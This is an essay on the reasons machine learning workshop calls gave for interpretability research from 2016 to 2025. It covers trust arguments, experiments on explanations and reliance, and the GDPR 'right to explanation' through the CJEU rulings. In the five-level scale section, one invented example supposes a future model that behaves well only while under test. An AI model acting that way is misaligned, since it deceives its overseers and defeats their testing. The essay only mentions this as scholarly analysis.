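# Why interpretability? The reasons given in machine learning workshop calls for papers, 2016 to 2025

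## The workshops, and how to read a call for papers

Interpretability is the study of how to make a machine learning model's workings or outputs understandable to people. A machine learning model is a program that learns its behavior from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. In a neural network, the kind of model behind most recent AI, that behavior depends on millions or billions of numerical settings. An engineer can print them all and still not know why the network rejected a loan application, so people call such models black boxes.

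Since 2016, researchers have run workshops on interpretability at the large machine learning conferences, mainly the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, or NIPS until 2018) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Before a workshop, its organizers publish a call for papers, which invites other researchers to submit work. Most calls include a few sentences on why researchers should study interpretability. Some organizers have written about doctors who need to trust a prediction, and others about AI systems that might deceive the people testing them. The same sentences often appear in the overview on the workshop's site and in the abstract in the conference program, so "call" here refers to all three.

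Researchers pursue interpretability (or "explainable AI", which has much the same aim) in several ways. Some build models that a person can read, such as a short list of if-then rules. Others explain a black-box model after it has been trained, for instance with a map of the pixels that most affected an image classifier's answer. This is called post-hoc explanation, and its known weakness is that an explanation can be plausible without matching what the model computed.

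Mechanistic interpretability is a newer branch, and ICML's *Tutorial on Mechanistic Interpretability for Language Models* (2025) treats it as a sub-field of interpretability. Its practitioners try to reverse engineer the computation inside a trained network from its weights, which are the settings that training fixes, and its activations, which are the values it computes for a particular input. The organizers of the 2024 mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML describe on its site a search for "circuits", the parts of a network that carry out a particular behavior. Mechanistic researchers also start from finished models, so "post hoc" would literally fit their work, but they tend to reject the label. *The First Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision*, a funding application on Manifund, presents such analysis as going beyond traditional post-hoc explanation.

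### How a workshop wins its place

A workshop is a meeting, usually one day long, on a much narrower subject than the conference it belongs to. In machine learning, workshop papers usually don't count as formal publications, unlike papers in the main conference, so researchers bring unfinished work or work under review elsewhere. One exception is the NIPS workshop *Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning* (2017), whose organizers planned to publish a selection of its papers as a book.

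To hold a workshop at one of these conferences, organizers write a proposal and compete for a slot. In *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2025*, Gomez Rodriguez, Fung and Papamarkou allowed three pages for the proposal and two for the organizers' credentials. Proposers had to name the problems they would like to see solved, explain why those problems matter, and show how their workshop differed from the hundreds before it. Reviewers then wrote assessments, and the workshop chairs chose by consensus and judgment, without adding up scores. Chairs and reviewers could not take part in decisions about workshops with organizers from their own organization.

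In 2024, ICML judged workshop proposals on ten criteria, including potential impact, novelty and clarity of purpose, and asked proposers to explain why the workshop would appeal to ICML audiences. When ICLR opened its first round of workshops in this form, for 2019, it asked why each topic was important for its community and listed interpretable machine learning first among its examples of new topics. The announcement was signed "Been and Graham", for the workshop chairs, Been Kim and Graham Taylor. Kim had co-organized interpretability workshops at both ICML and NIPS in 2016, so the field had a supporter among the selectors by the time its organizers applied to ICLR. Dieng, Oala and colleagues write in *Guidance for ICLR Workshop Proposals 2025* that competition has since increased.

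Gomez Rodriguez and colleagues told workshop proposers that membership in a series neither helps nor hinders a proposal, though some freshness is welcome. Returning organizers thus have a motive to present their subject as new, and a call's wording can change faster than the research behind it. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, by Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, strengthens that motive by adding a "Why now?" criterion, under which proposers must say what risks may arise if the workshop does not happen at once. This criterion came too late to explain any urgency in the calls of 2016 to 2025, but organizers already had reason to sound timely, since ICML was scoring proposals for "emerging" topics in 2024.

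### Whom a call has to persuade

Workshop organizers write first for the chairs who select workshops, and at least some public abstracts are proposal text that nobody rewrote. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, the ICML program abstract for 2026, opens with "We propose a third Workshop" and reports that the previous one drew over 600 people. Only the chairs needed those facts. The abstract of ICML's *2nd Workshop on Interpretable Machine Learning in Healthcare (IMLH)* (2022) explains why the workshop "appeals to ICML audiences", which is almost exactly what ICML's 2024 proposal form asks for.

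Organizers then reach potential submitters through mailing lists. The email for NIPS's *Transparent and Interpretable Machine Learning in Safety Critical Environments* (2017) begins with an apology for cross-posting and a warning that the main conference has already sold out. Organizers who want many papers have to write a broad call. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) began inviting papers on July 13, nine days after the date NeurIPS had set for its decisions, and welcomed any work that submitters could convincingly argue furthered the field. The 2024 edition had drawn more than 140 submissions and accepted 93. Researchers who agree on little else can all answer a call this broad, and they need not share its stated reasons.

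Funders are the remaining audience. NIPS told proposers in 2017 that it paid no travel costs for workshop speakers and that some workshops had found outside funds. ICML repeated this in 2024, as did NeurIPS for its Mexico City workshops in 2025. ICLR asked for a funding plan, including sponsorships, with its 2019 proposals. The 2025 vision workshop's organizers presented their scientific rationale and topic list to donors on Manifund, a website where projects apply for funding. A rationale written for donors may stress different benefits from one written for reviewers, although in this case much of the text would suit both.

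### Reasons, topics and talks

A word such as "trust" or "safety" can appear in several places on a workshop's pages, and these do not count equally as evidence of the organizers' reasons for interpretability. A stated reason is a claim about why interpretability matters. A listed topic is a kind of work the organizers will consider. A talk or accepted paper presents the views of its speaker or authors.

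The 2017 program entry for ICML's *Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)* lists ten topics, including verifying, diagnosing and debugging machine learning systems. The reasons follow in two paragraphs about people who make important decisions with a model's help, and they include trust but not debugging. In the same year, the organizers of a NIPS symposium on interpretable machine learning put "Safe AI and AI Ethics" on their topic list, between automatic scientific discovery and causality. This shows that they would read such papers, but it is no evidence that they thought safety was the point of the field.

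Talks can mislead in the same way. In the workshop book of NIPS (2016), the organizers of Interpretable Machine Learning for Complex Systems justify the subject by saying that it gives insight into data and leads to better models. Rich Caruana raises trust in medical models a page later, in the abstract of his talk. Another speaker, Finale Doshi-Velez, presented joint work with Been Kim, one of the organizers, and argued that the desire for "interpretability" was as vague as a desire for "good predictions". An organizer's own research could therefore be somewhat at odds with the confident tone of her workshop's abstract. By 2025 NeurIPS had barred organizers from speaking at their own workshops, which makes it even riskier to read a talk as the organizers' case.

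The gap between a workshop's contents and its organizers' views is wider for papers. The list in Kim, Varshney and Weller (2018), *Proceedings of the 2018 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning*, includes a study of whether a model's stated accuracy affects people's trust in it. The title is an empirical question, and listing the paper does not commit the organizers to an answer.

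Organizers also give reasons for their workshops outside the calls for papers. *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* welcomes the workshop as a sign that the field is gaining academic legitimacy. This announcement was posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on making AI systems pursue what people intend. The introduction on the workshop's own site contains no such remark. Remarks like this can be more candid than a call, but they are a different kind of evidence.

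### What survives of the calls

The record is incomplete, and readers could easily mistake a gap in it for a reason the organizers never gave. Program abstracts are often shorter than the sites they point to. The NIPS program entry for the 2017 workshop on safety-critical environments omits a passage on European law that appeared on the workshop's own site, so anyone who read only the program would conclude that the organizers had no legal motive. Entries for the WHI series also differ. The 2017 entry gives reasons about decision makers that are missing from the 2016 entry in ICML's *All workshops at a glance* and from the 2020 entry by Weller, Xiang and colleagues, *5th ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)*. All three entries share a sentence about this being an exciting time for the subject. Organizers reuse text, so a sentence that reappears four years later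 is weak evidence that anyone had reconsidered it.

Sites also vanish or change under the same address. An unofficial copy of the 2025 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's site includes the workshop's rationale, but a later copy shows the 2026 edition instead. The official NeurIPS program for December 7, 2025 lists the 2025 workshop's organizers and hours but has no abstract. The official entry for *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision*, by Rott Shaham, Gandelsman and colleagues, has a standard notice about schedules in place of the abstract. One copy of the entry for *Scientific Methods for Understanding Neural Networks*, by Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues, includes the rationale, but another has the schedule without it.

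Less evidence survives for other workshops. *Proceedings of the 2017 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Kim, Malioutov and colleagues, 2017) contains a date and a list of papers. The NIPS 2018 workshop book has a line for a workshop on audio, speech and language. A conference write-up by the advertising company Taboola names the Safe Machine Learning workshop at ICLR 2019 but does not give its purpose.

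The table lists only some of the workshops from these years. A workshop counts as an interpretability workshop if that is its main subject, and as a safety workshop if its main subject is reliable or safe AI and interpretability is at most one topic among others. Two events are borderline. Adebayo, Lakkaraju and colleagues, in *Debugging Machine Learning Models*, frame their subject as a safety challenge, so it goes under safety. The workshop on scientific methods is about understanding networks by experiment, so it is closer to interpretability.

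| Date | Workshop | Conference | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 23, 2016 | Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI) | ICML | Interpretability |
| June 23, 2016 | Visualization for Deep Learning | ICML | Interpretability |
| June 23, 2016 | Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild | ICML | Safety |
| December 9, 2016 | Interpretable Machine Learning for Complex Systems | NIPS | Interpretability |
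| December 9, 2016 | Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild | NIPS | Safety |
| August 10, 2017 | WHI | ICML | Interpretability |
| December 7, 2017 | Interpretable Machine Learning (symposium) | NIPS | Interpretability |
| December 8, 2017 | Transparent and Interpretable Machine Learning in Safety Critical Environments | NIPS | Interpretability |
| December 2017 | Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning: Now What? | NIPS | Interpretability |
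| July 14, 2018 | WHI | ICML | Interpretability |
| December 2018 | Interpretability and Robustness in Audio, Speech, and Language | NIPS | Interpretability |
| May 2019 | Debugging Machine Learning Models | ICLR | Safety (borderline) |
| May 2019 | Safe Machine Learning: Specification, Robustness, and Assurance | ICLR | Safety |
| July 17, 2020 | WHI, fifth edition | ICML | Interpretability |
| December 2021 | Explainable AI for Debugging and Diagnosis | NeurIPS | Interpretability |
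| July 2022 | Interpretable Machine Learning in Healthcare, second edition | ICML | Interpretability |
| July 27, 2024 | Mechanistic Interpretability | ICML | Interpretability |
| December 15, 2024 | Scientific Methods for Understanding Neural Networks | NeurIPS | Interpretability (borderline) |
| June 2025 | Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision | CVPR, a computer vision conference | Interpretability |
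| December 7, 2025 | CogInterp: Interpreting Cognition in Deep Learning Models | NeurIPS | Interpretability |
| December 7, 2025 | Mechanistic Interpretability | NeurIPS | Interpretability |

### Five levels of explicitness

Organizers who mention danger can mean anything from a misread X-ray to the end of humanity. Catastrophic-risk language is wording that gives large-scale or irreversible harm to society from AI as a reason for the work. A lot of wording comes close to this definition without meeting it, so a five-step scale is used to separate the cases. The examples are invented.

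| Level | What the organizers mention | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No harm | "Knowing what networks learn will help us design better ones." |
| 1 | Costly errors in present uses | "A hospital that cannot inspect its triage model may send the wrong patients home." |
| 2 | Dangers that grow with more advanced or misaligned systems | "The more capable our models become, the more a badly chosen goal will cost us." |
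| 3 | Systems that deceive people or resist oversight | "A future model may behave well only while it is under test." |
| 4 | Catastrophe or extinction | "If we cannot inspect advanced AI, humanity may lose control of its future for good." |

A call's score is the highest level that any of its stated reasons reaches. Items on a topic list do not raise the score, and neither do figures of speech. For example, an organizer who writes that vision systems "fail catastrophically" in fog is describing a bad error, which is level 1. The scale measures how openly the organizers name a harm, not how likely they think it is or how much they care about it.

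Each call gets two scores, one for the whole text and one for the passage on interpretability. If the organizers of a safety workshop open with the risk of human extinction and then list interpretability among twenty topics without further comment, the whole text is scored at level 4 and the passage on interpretability at level 0. The passage gets level 0 because the organizers never said that interpretability would reduce the risk.

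## Trust: models that doctors, judges and managers will use

The trust argument is that people won't rely on a model they can't understand, and an accurate model that nobody relies on does no good. The organizers of ICML's WHI series made this argument most fully in the program entry for their second edition, in 2017.

### The argument of 2017

ICML's entry for WHI 2017 describes doctors choosing treatments, judges deciding on prison sentences, and business executives deciding whether to enter a market or buy another company. The organizers wrote that such decisions can have profound consequences, and that people increasingly make them with the help of models learned from historical data.

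Researchers had begun using deep neural networks, kernel methods (which judge a new case by its similarity to past ones) and large ensembles (which pool the predictions of many models). These often predict very accurately, but the organizers warned that "their black-box nature offers little comfort to decision makers". They concluded that predictions would be "adopted, trusted, and safely used by decision makers in mission-critical applications" only if researchers developed methods whose models are interpretable and also predict extremely well. They closed with the benefit to their own readers, who could then see machine learning have an impact on applications that matter.

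The phrase "adopted, trusted, and safely used" is the weak point, because each of these can happen without the others. A hospital can adopt a model that its doctors distrust, and doctors can trust a model that is wrong. Safe use requires doctors to follow the good predictions and reject the bad ones. Feeling comfortable with the model doesn't guarantee that, and the organizers gave no argument linking the two.

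"Safely" has a narrow meaning here, which is that a person who uses a prediction to make a decision does not decide badly. The organizers did not describe any such error, but their mention of prison sentences and medical treatment makes the stakes clear enough. This puts the 2017 entry at level 1 on the explicitness scale, both as a whole and in its case for interpretability. At least one person involved, Adrian Weller, knew a broader use of the word. He edited the 2017 proceedings with Kim and colleagues, and the year before he had co-organized an ICML workshop on reliable machine learning whose organizers wanted AI systems to be "robust and beneficial in the long run". The WHI entry does not mention a goal like this.

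### What can be said for it

Another WHI organizer, Kush Varshney, defended the missing step in 2018. "Why Interpretability in Machine Learning?", which he wrote with four co-authors and which appeared in the proceedings that Kim and colleagues edited that year, treats the model and its user as one system. The model passes its output to a person, who combines it with information the model lacks, such as something a patient mentioned in conversation. In the paper's mathematical setting, an interpretable model passes on finer-grained information than a black box does, and Varshney and his co-authors proved that the person and the interpretable model together make better decisions. Comparing the accuracy of the two models without the person therefore measures the wrong thing. But the proof assumes that the person combines the information well, and experiments are needed to find out whether real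 people do.

Some evidence from practice supports the claim about adoption. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, describe other researchers' interviews with people who build models in the public sector. An analytics lead at a tax agency felt pressure to give customers the logic behind the agency's systems, and another interviewee felt similar pressure from business users. Both gave up more complex models for simpler ones. Researchers have found simple models to be nearly as accurate as complex ones on many tasks, including some in criminal justice and healthcare, so it was not unreasonable for the organizers to demand both interpretability and accuracy.

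Explanations can also lower trust, and sometimes they should. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach cite the writer Cathy O'Neil's example of a school evaluation system that rated a teacher very differently from one year to the next. The system used only students' test scores. If the administrators had known this, they could have given its ratings less weight. A defender of the 2017 argument can therefore say that interpretability was never meant to make people trust all models. The organizers' wording allows this reading, though "little comfort" suggests that they saw too little trust as the problem.

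### The other WHI texts

ICML's entry for the first WHI doesn't mention doctors, judges or executives. The workshop's organizers, Varshney, Been Kim and Dmitry Malioutov, called 2016 "a very exciting time" for the subject. They said that advances in large-scale optimization and Bayesian inference (a way of updating probabilities on evidence) had made black-box models possible, and that researchers were starting to use the same advances to build interpretable ones. This explains why the work had become feasible, but not why anyone needs it. The entry mentions no harm, so it scores 0.

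The invited speakers were more varied than this technical pitch suggests. The *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2016) list the economist Susan Athey, the psychologist Jacob Feldman, and Rich Caruana, known for a pneumonia model with a dangerous hidden fault. A contributed paper by Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman dealt with European law. So people at the workshop were already discussing what interpretability was for, even though the program entry didn't mention it.

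The surviving site for ICML's 2018 WHI has a call and a full program but no rationale, so there is nothing to score. The call invited position papers and descriptions of open problems as well as finished work. The program included papers on fraud detection, education and electrocardiograms, and ended with a panel called "Machine Learning that Matters Now". At least the speakers and authors were still interested in real uses.

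There was no separate WHI in 2019. The organizers worked with those of a workshop on interactive data analysis to run ICML's *Human In the Loop Learning (HILL)* (2019), which covered interpretable systems alongside subjects such as data annotation. When WHI returned in 2020, Weller and colleagues kept the sentence about exciting times and added that interpretability "forms a key bridge" between machine learning and other AI research, such as machine reasoning and planning. That reason matters to AI researchers but would mean little to a judge, so the program entry scores 0, like the one for 2016. In the email call for the ICML (2020) workshop, however, the organizers announced a special focus on "Interpretability in Practice" and encouraged papers on practical applications. They were still interested in users, then, and the 2017 argument may have been left out of the program entry only because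 the entry was short.

### "The doctor just won't accept that!"

The machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton attacked this style of argument in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), a short paper for that December's NIPS symposium on interpretable machine learning. The organizers had asked for perspectives "either for or against interpretability in general".

Lipton agreed that people have good reason to feel uneasy about machine learning, for instance when software decides who gets a loan without understanding what a loan is. But he objected that "the doctor won't accept it" is not enough to base a field of research on. Researchers would first have to find out exactly what the doctor won't accept and what she wants instead, and then ask whether what she wants is reasonable and possible. He had also complained at WHI 2016 that researchers seldom defined their motives for interpretability.

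The objection has force because a doctor who rejects a black box may want proof that someone tested the model on patients like hers, a reason she can give the patient, or a way to notice when the model goes wrong. A list of the factors that most affected a prediction might help her give the patient a reason without showing that the model was tested on similar patients. And if doctors accept a model once it comes with an explanation, a plausible but false explanation will persuade them just as well. This is a practical worry with post-hoc methods. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach note that some of them even give different explanations for similar predictions on similar cases, citing a paper that David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola presented at WHI in 2018.

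The WHI organizers did ask for safe use as well as acceptance, but they did not say what an explanation must enable a person to do before the use counts as safe. Kim herself pointed out, in a 2017 paper with Finale Doshi-Velez, that interpretability is hard to evaluate and that researchers tended to fall back on knowing it when they saw it. The 2018 WHI program opened with "Interpretable to Whom?", a paper on whose needs an explanation should meet.

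### An experiment on stated accuracy

Also at WHI 2018, Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach presented work on what makes people trust a model. Their full study, *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), reports three experiments with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

Each participant judged forty real speed dates. For each one, they read about the two people, predicted whether one would want to see the other again, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their answer. In the largest experiment, with 1,994 participants, some were told nothing about the model's accuracy, while others were told it had been right in 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of earlier cases. These figures were true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies. But all four models made the same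 predictions for the forty dates, so any difference in trust between the groups came only from the stated accuracy.

People who were told the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than people who were told 60%, 70% or nothing. Yin and colleagues found that the stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often participants switched to the model's answer after first disagreeing with it. Halfway through, the researchers showed each participant their own score and the model's, which was 80% in every group. After that, the stated accuracy accounted for only 1.4% of the variation. Some participants also earned ten cents for each correct answer, which made no detectable difference to their trust.

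In the second experiment, 757 people used models that predicted either 55% or 100% of the first twenty dates correctly. After a perfect run, people still trusted the model more if they had been told its accuracy was 90% than if they had been told it was 60%. After a run of 55%, the stated accuracy no longer had a detectable effect. In the third experiment, with 1,042 people, the accuracy people had seen affected their trust whether the stated accuracy was 50% or 90%.

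None of the participants saw the inside of a model. They adjusted their trust to a claim about its accuracy and then to its record, which makes it less clear that people need to see inside a model to be comfortable using it. It is uncertain how far this applies to hospitals. The participants were laypeople, and Yin and colleagues caution that very high stakes, such as a doctor's life-or-death decisions, might matter. Doctors also rarely get accuracy feedback after twenty patients. Where feedback is slow or missing, seeing inside the model may be more useful.

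### Do explanations improve reliance on AI advice?

Wortman Vaughan and Wallach also took part in a more direct test of the 2017 argument, with Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh as first author. Participants predicted apartment prices with the help of a model that used either two features or eight. Some saw the model as a black box, and others saw a simple formula with the weight of each feature, which was the kind of readable model the WHI organizers had asked for. The model's prediction for a given apartment was the same in every version. People who saw the two-feature formula understood the model better, in that they were best at guessing what it would predict, but they were no more likely to follow it when doing so would have helped. Unexpectedly, people who could see the formula were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, probably because they had too much information.

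Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between a system's explainability and its users' trust. This is encouraging for anyone who wants people to adopt AI systems, but it doesn't show whether the systems deserved the trust.

Decision quality is a better guide. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people chose between two options, such as whether a review was genuine or fake. ("XAI" is explainable AI.) People who had AI advice with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, a moderate effect. Their advantage over people who had the same kind of advice without explanations was only 0.09, in data from 7,706 participants. In the most carefully conducted studies, this advantage was 0.05,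 too small to distinguish from zero, and in those with a high risk of bias, it was 0.28. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Most of the benefit seems to come from the advice rather than the explanations.

Haag counted correct decisions, which doesn't show whether people had become better at telling good advice from bad. Researchers call it appropriate reliance when people follow advice that is right and override advice that is wrong. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice. All of the gain came from cases where the AI was right, in which people followed it 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. When the AI was wrong, they overrode it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could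 be chance. The explanations seem to have made people more willing to agree but no better at judging when they should. That helps as long as the AI is usually right, but being "safely used" would require better judgment.

Doctors may differ from paid online participants, and several reviews deal with them specifically. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, say clinicians should trust AI enough to be comfortable with it, but still overrule it when their own sound judgment differs. According to the summary in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, the review found that clear, concise and clinically relevant explanations can raise trust, while confusing or demanding ones can leave it unchanged or reduce it.

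The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* supports the WHI organizers more than the experiments with laypeople do. Explanations often raised clinicians' trust in highly effective systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, although they occasionally led clinicians to accept more of the AI's mistakes. Clinicians' trust also predicted whether they accepted a recommendation, as the organizers had assumed in 2017. More experienced clinicians trusted AI less than their junior colleagues did, who had more to gain from it. However, clinicians often could not tell whether an individual recommendation was correct, and their decisions became much worse when the AI was wrong.

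## Law: the claimed right to an explanation

The experiments on trust measured whether people who use a model make better decisions when they have an explanation. A legal right to an explanation would instead serve the applicant or patient the decision is about, who may want to challenge it. Companies would have to respect that right by a deadline, even if explanations did nothing for their own staff. In 2016 this gave interpretability researchers a reason for their work that didn't depend on how doctors or judges behave.

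### From a workshop paper to a call for papers

In *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2016), a paper at the first WHI workshop, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the EU's new General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would effectively create a "right to explanation", under which people could ask why an algorithm had reached its decision about them. The EU had adopted the GDPR, its main law on personal data, in April 2016, and it would apply from May 25, 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes on its own when they seriously affect a person. Goodman and Flaxman thought it could prohibit many algorithms then in use for credit scoring, insurance, advertising and social networks.

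Goodman and Flaxman argued that a trained model can be explained only if people can understand it, and that an adequate explanation would at least show how the inputs relate to the prediction. This is easy for linear models and hardest for neural networks. The regulation allowed fines of up to 20 million euros or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, so companies had reason to hesitate before using a model they couldn't explain. Goodman and Flaxman still welcomed the law as a chance for computer scientists to take the lead in designing algorithms that avoid discrimination and can be explained.

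The claim appeared in a call for papers the next year. Alessandra Tosi, Alfredo Vellido and Mauricio Álvarez, who worked in Britain and Spain, organized the NIPS workshop on safety-critical environments. They wrote that the GDPR's article on automated decisions establishes a policy on "the right of citizens to receive an explanation for algorithmic decisions". Goodman and Flaxman had used nearly the same words, so the organizers probably took the point from them. The organizers warned that the policy could "jeopardize" the use of any method that people cannot comprehend and interpret, at least where it affects individuals, and that this put interpretability at the forefront of the field's concerns.

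The organizers said the regulation would go into effect in April 2018, a month before it did, perhaps because they counted two years from its adoption. A bigger problem is that Article 22 doesn't contain the word "explanation". Article 22 also fits the workshop's main domains badly. These were healthcare, autonomous systems, and complaints and liability in data-driven industries. A factory robot can injure a worker without making any decision of the kind Article 22 covers, and a doctor who treats a model's diagnosis as advice still makes the decision herself. The organizers thought the law might affect safety-critical environments "in particular", but it was a greater concern for credit agencies, which they didn't mention.

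The NIPS program abstract lacks the legal passage but still has the sentence before it, on privacy, ethics, liability and accountability. The regulation was the organizers' most timely reason, but they had cited it as an example of these issues, so they could cut it and still have an argument.

The call's case for interpretability scores 0 on the explicitness scale because the only thing it presents as at risk is the use of certain methods. The whole text also scores 0, which is surprisingly low for a workshop with "safety critical" in its title. It scores 0 because the organizers mentioned life-threatening conditions and harmful behavior by machine learning systems only as subjects for papers.

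### The text of the regulation

The dispute over the right to explanation concerns a few provisions, which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) later had to interpret together.

| Provision | What it gives a person | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22(1) and (2) | A right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, for decisions authorized by law, and for explicit consent. | Yes |
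| Article 22(3) | Safeguards under the contract and consent exceptions: at least human intervention, a chance to express a view, and a chance to contest the decision | Yes |
| Articles 13(2)(f) and 14(2)(g) | Notice of such automated decisions, with "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the envisaged consequences | Yes |
| Article 15(1)(h) | The same information, on request | Yes |
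| Recital 71 | The safeguards of Article 22(3), plus a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" | No |

Recitals form the preamble of an EU law. Judges use them to interpret the articles, but a recital can't create a right by itself. The only provision that mentions an explanation is a recital, so it isn't binding.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017) that the regulation gave people only a limited right to be informed about how a system works in general, with no binding right to the reasons for a specific decision. A company can describe the system before it decides anything, but can give reasons for a decision only afterwards. Legislators had considered including an explanation among the binding safeguards but left it only in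 the non-binding recital, so its absence from Article 22 looked deliberate. Articles 13 and 14 cover what a company must tell people when it obtains their data, when there is usually no decision to explain. Article 15 lets people ask later, but it uses the same wording, and the "envisaged" consequences it mentions are future ones.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that Articles 13 to 15 do amount to a right to explanation, whether or not they use the word. They argued that information is meaningful only if it means something to the person who gets it, and that this person needs it to use other rights, such as the right to contest a decision. Someone who doesn't know why a bank turned them down, for example, can hardly contest the refusal.

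They also doubted that a model's general workings can be separated from the reasons for a specific decision. If a model always returns the same output for the same input, anyone who fully understands its logic and knows their own data can work out why it decided as it did. This is true of a short formula, but it doesn't help much with a neural network, whose full logic no customer could follow. Their argument from the purpose of the law is stronger because it does not depend on the type of model.

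### Explaining a decision without opening the model

One of the speakers at the 2017 workshop had just co-written *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), which weakened the organizers' warning by describing the final GDPR as requiring explanation only "in very limited contexts". The group that wrote it, which included lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, was more interested in what an explanation would have to contain if a law did require one.

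The paper looks for the answer in how American law treats people, where the duty to explain varies a great deal. A judge who hands down a criminal sentence has to give reasons, but nobody can compel a jury to say why it believed a witness. Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for injuries from a badly designed product whatever its reasons for the design. In general, people expect an explanation if a decision affects someone other than the decision maker, if knowing about an error would be useful, and if there is some reason to suspect one.

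The content of a legal explanation varies much less. Doshi-Velez and colleagues found that people usually want to know whether and how certain factors affected the outcome. A rejected borrower might ask what the main factors were, whether a higher income would have changed the decision, or why the bank accepted a neighbor with similar finances.

An investigator can answer such questions without looking inside the model, just as nobody needs to trace the signals in a judge's neurons. The investigator changes one input at a time, reruns the model and sees whether the output changes. The group also proposed a formal check for explanations. Suppose an AI system receives inputs *x*, such as an applicant's income and payment history, and returns a prediction *ŷ*. A separate explanation system supplies a simple, readable rule *e*ₓ that makes its own prediction *ỹ* from the same inputs. The rule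 is faithful in this case if *ỹ* equals *ŷ* for *x* and for slightly different inputs. It may fail for a very different applicant, who would get a separate rule.

A regulator could then measure how often explanations are faithful, and could require them in certain contexts or in a certain share of cases. Companies could also keep their models secret. If this is correct, a legal right to explanation would not jeopardize black-box methods in the way the workshop's organizers feared, because a bank, for example, could keep its neural network and test it from outside.

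Doshi-Velez and colleagues acknowledged that the approach has limits. A self-driving car receives sensor readings, and someone has to train a system to turn these into terms such as "pedestrian" before a rule can use them. This is hard if nobody knows in advance which terms will matter, as often happens in lawsuits. AI systems also don't keep records of their decisions unless designers plan for it, which could be a burden for small companies. And if developers reject every solution they can't explain, their system may be less accurate. The group thought that, for some uses, statistics on a system's performance would be a better way to hold its owner accountable. They recommended that, for now, the law should expect about as much explanation from AI systems as from people.

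### Two disputes over credit scores

The dispute reached the EU's highest court through a case about credit scoring. Private agencies calculate a score for how likely a person is to pay, and banks or telephone companies use it to accept or refuse customers. A refused customer might not be owed an explanation by anyone, because the agency could say that it only calculated the score and its client made the decision, while the client could say that it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

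The CJEU closed this gap on December 7, 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. This was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The judges ruled that a score is itself an automated decision if the agency's clients give it a determining role in granting credit. The Court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), states that such scoring is prohibited in principle unless an exception applies. The referring German court believed that banks did use SCHUFA's scores this way. A decision can therefore count as "solely" automated even if a bank employee passes it on to the customer.

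The second case concerned the explanation itself. A mobile telephone operator in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell CK about the logic involved, and the company challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret. It had told CK that certain social and demographic data about her had "equal weighting" in her score. The score it disclosed to her showed very good credit, but the operator had received an assessment that she was not creditworthy.

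CK won, but the agency gave her no more information, so a court in Vienna had to decide what it must disclose. An expert appointed by the court suggested that the agency disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have had to list other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this. The court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

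On February 27, 2025, the CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The right covers both how the automated mechanism works and the result for the person concerned. The judges reasoned that the provision's purpose is to help people use their right to state their view and contest an automated decision, which they can't fully do without understanding the reasons for it. They used Recital 71 to help interpret the article, but derived the right from the binding text.

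The CJEU then said that the company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", concisely and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The company can't refuse on the grounds that the system is too complex. However, a complicated formula does not count as an explanation, and neither does a detailed account of every step, since most people could not understand either. The judges suggested it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

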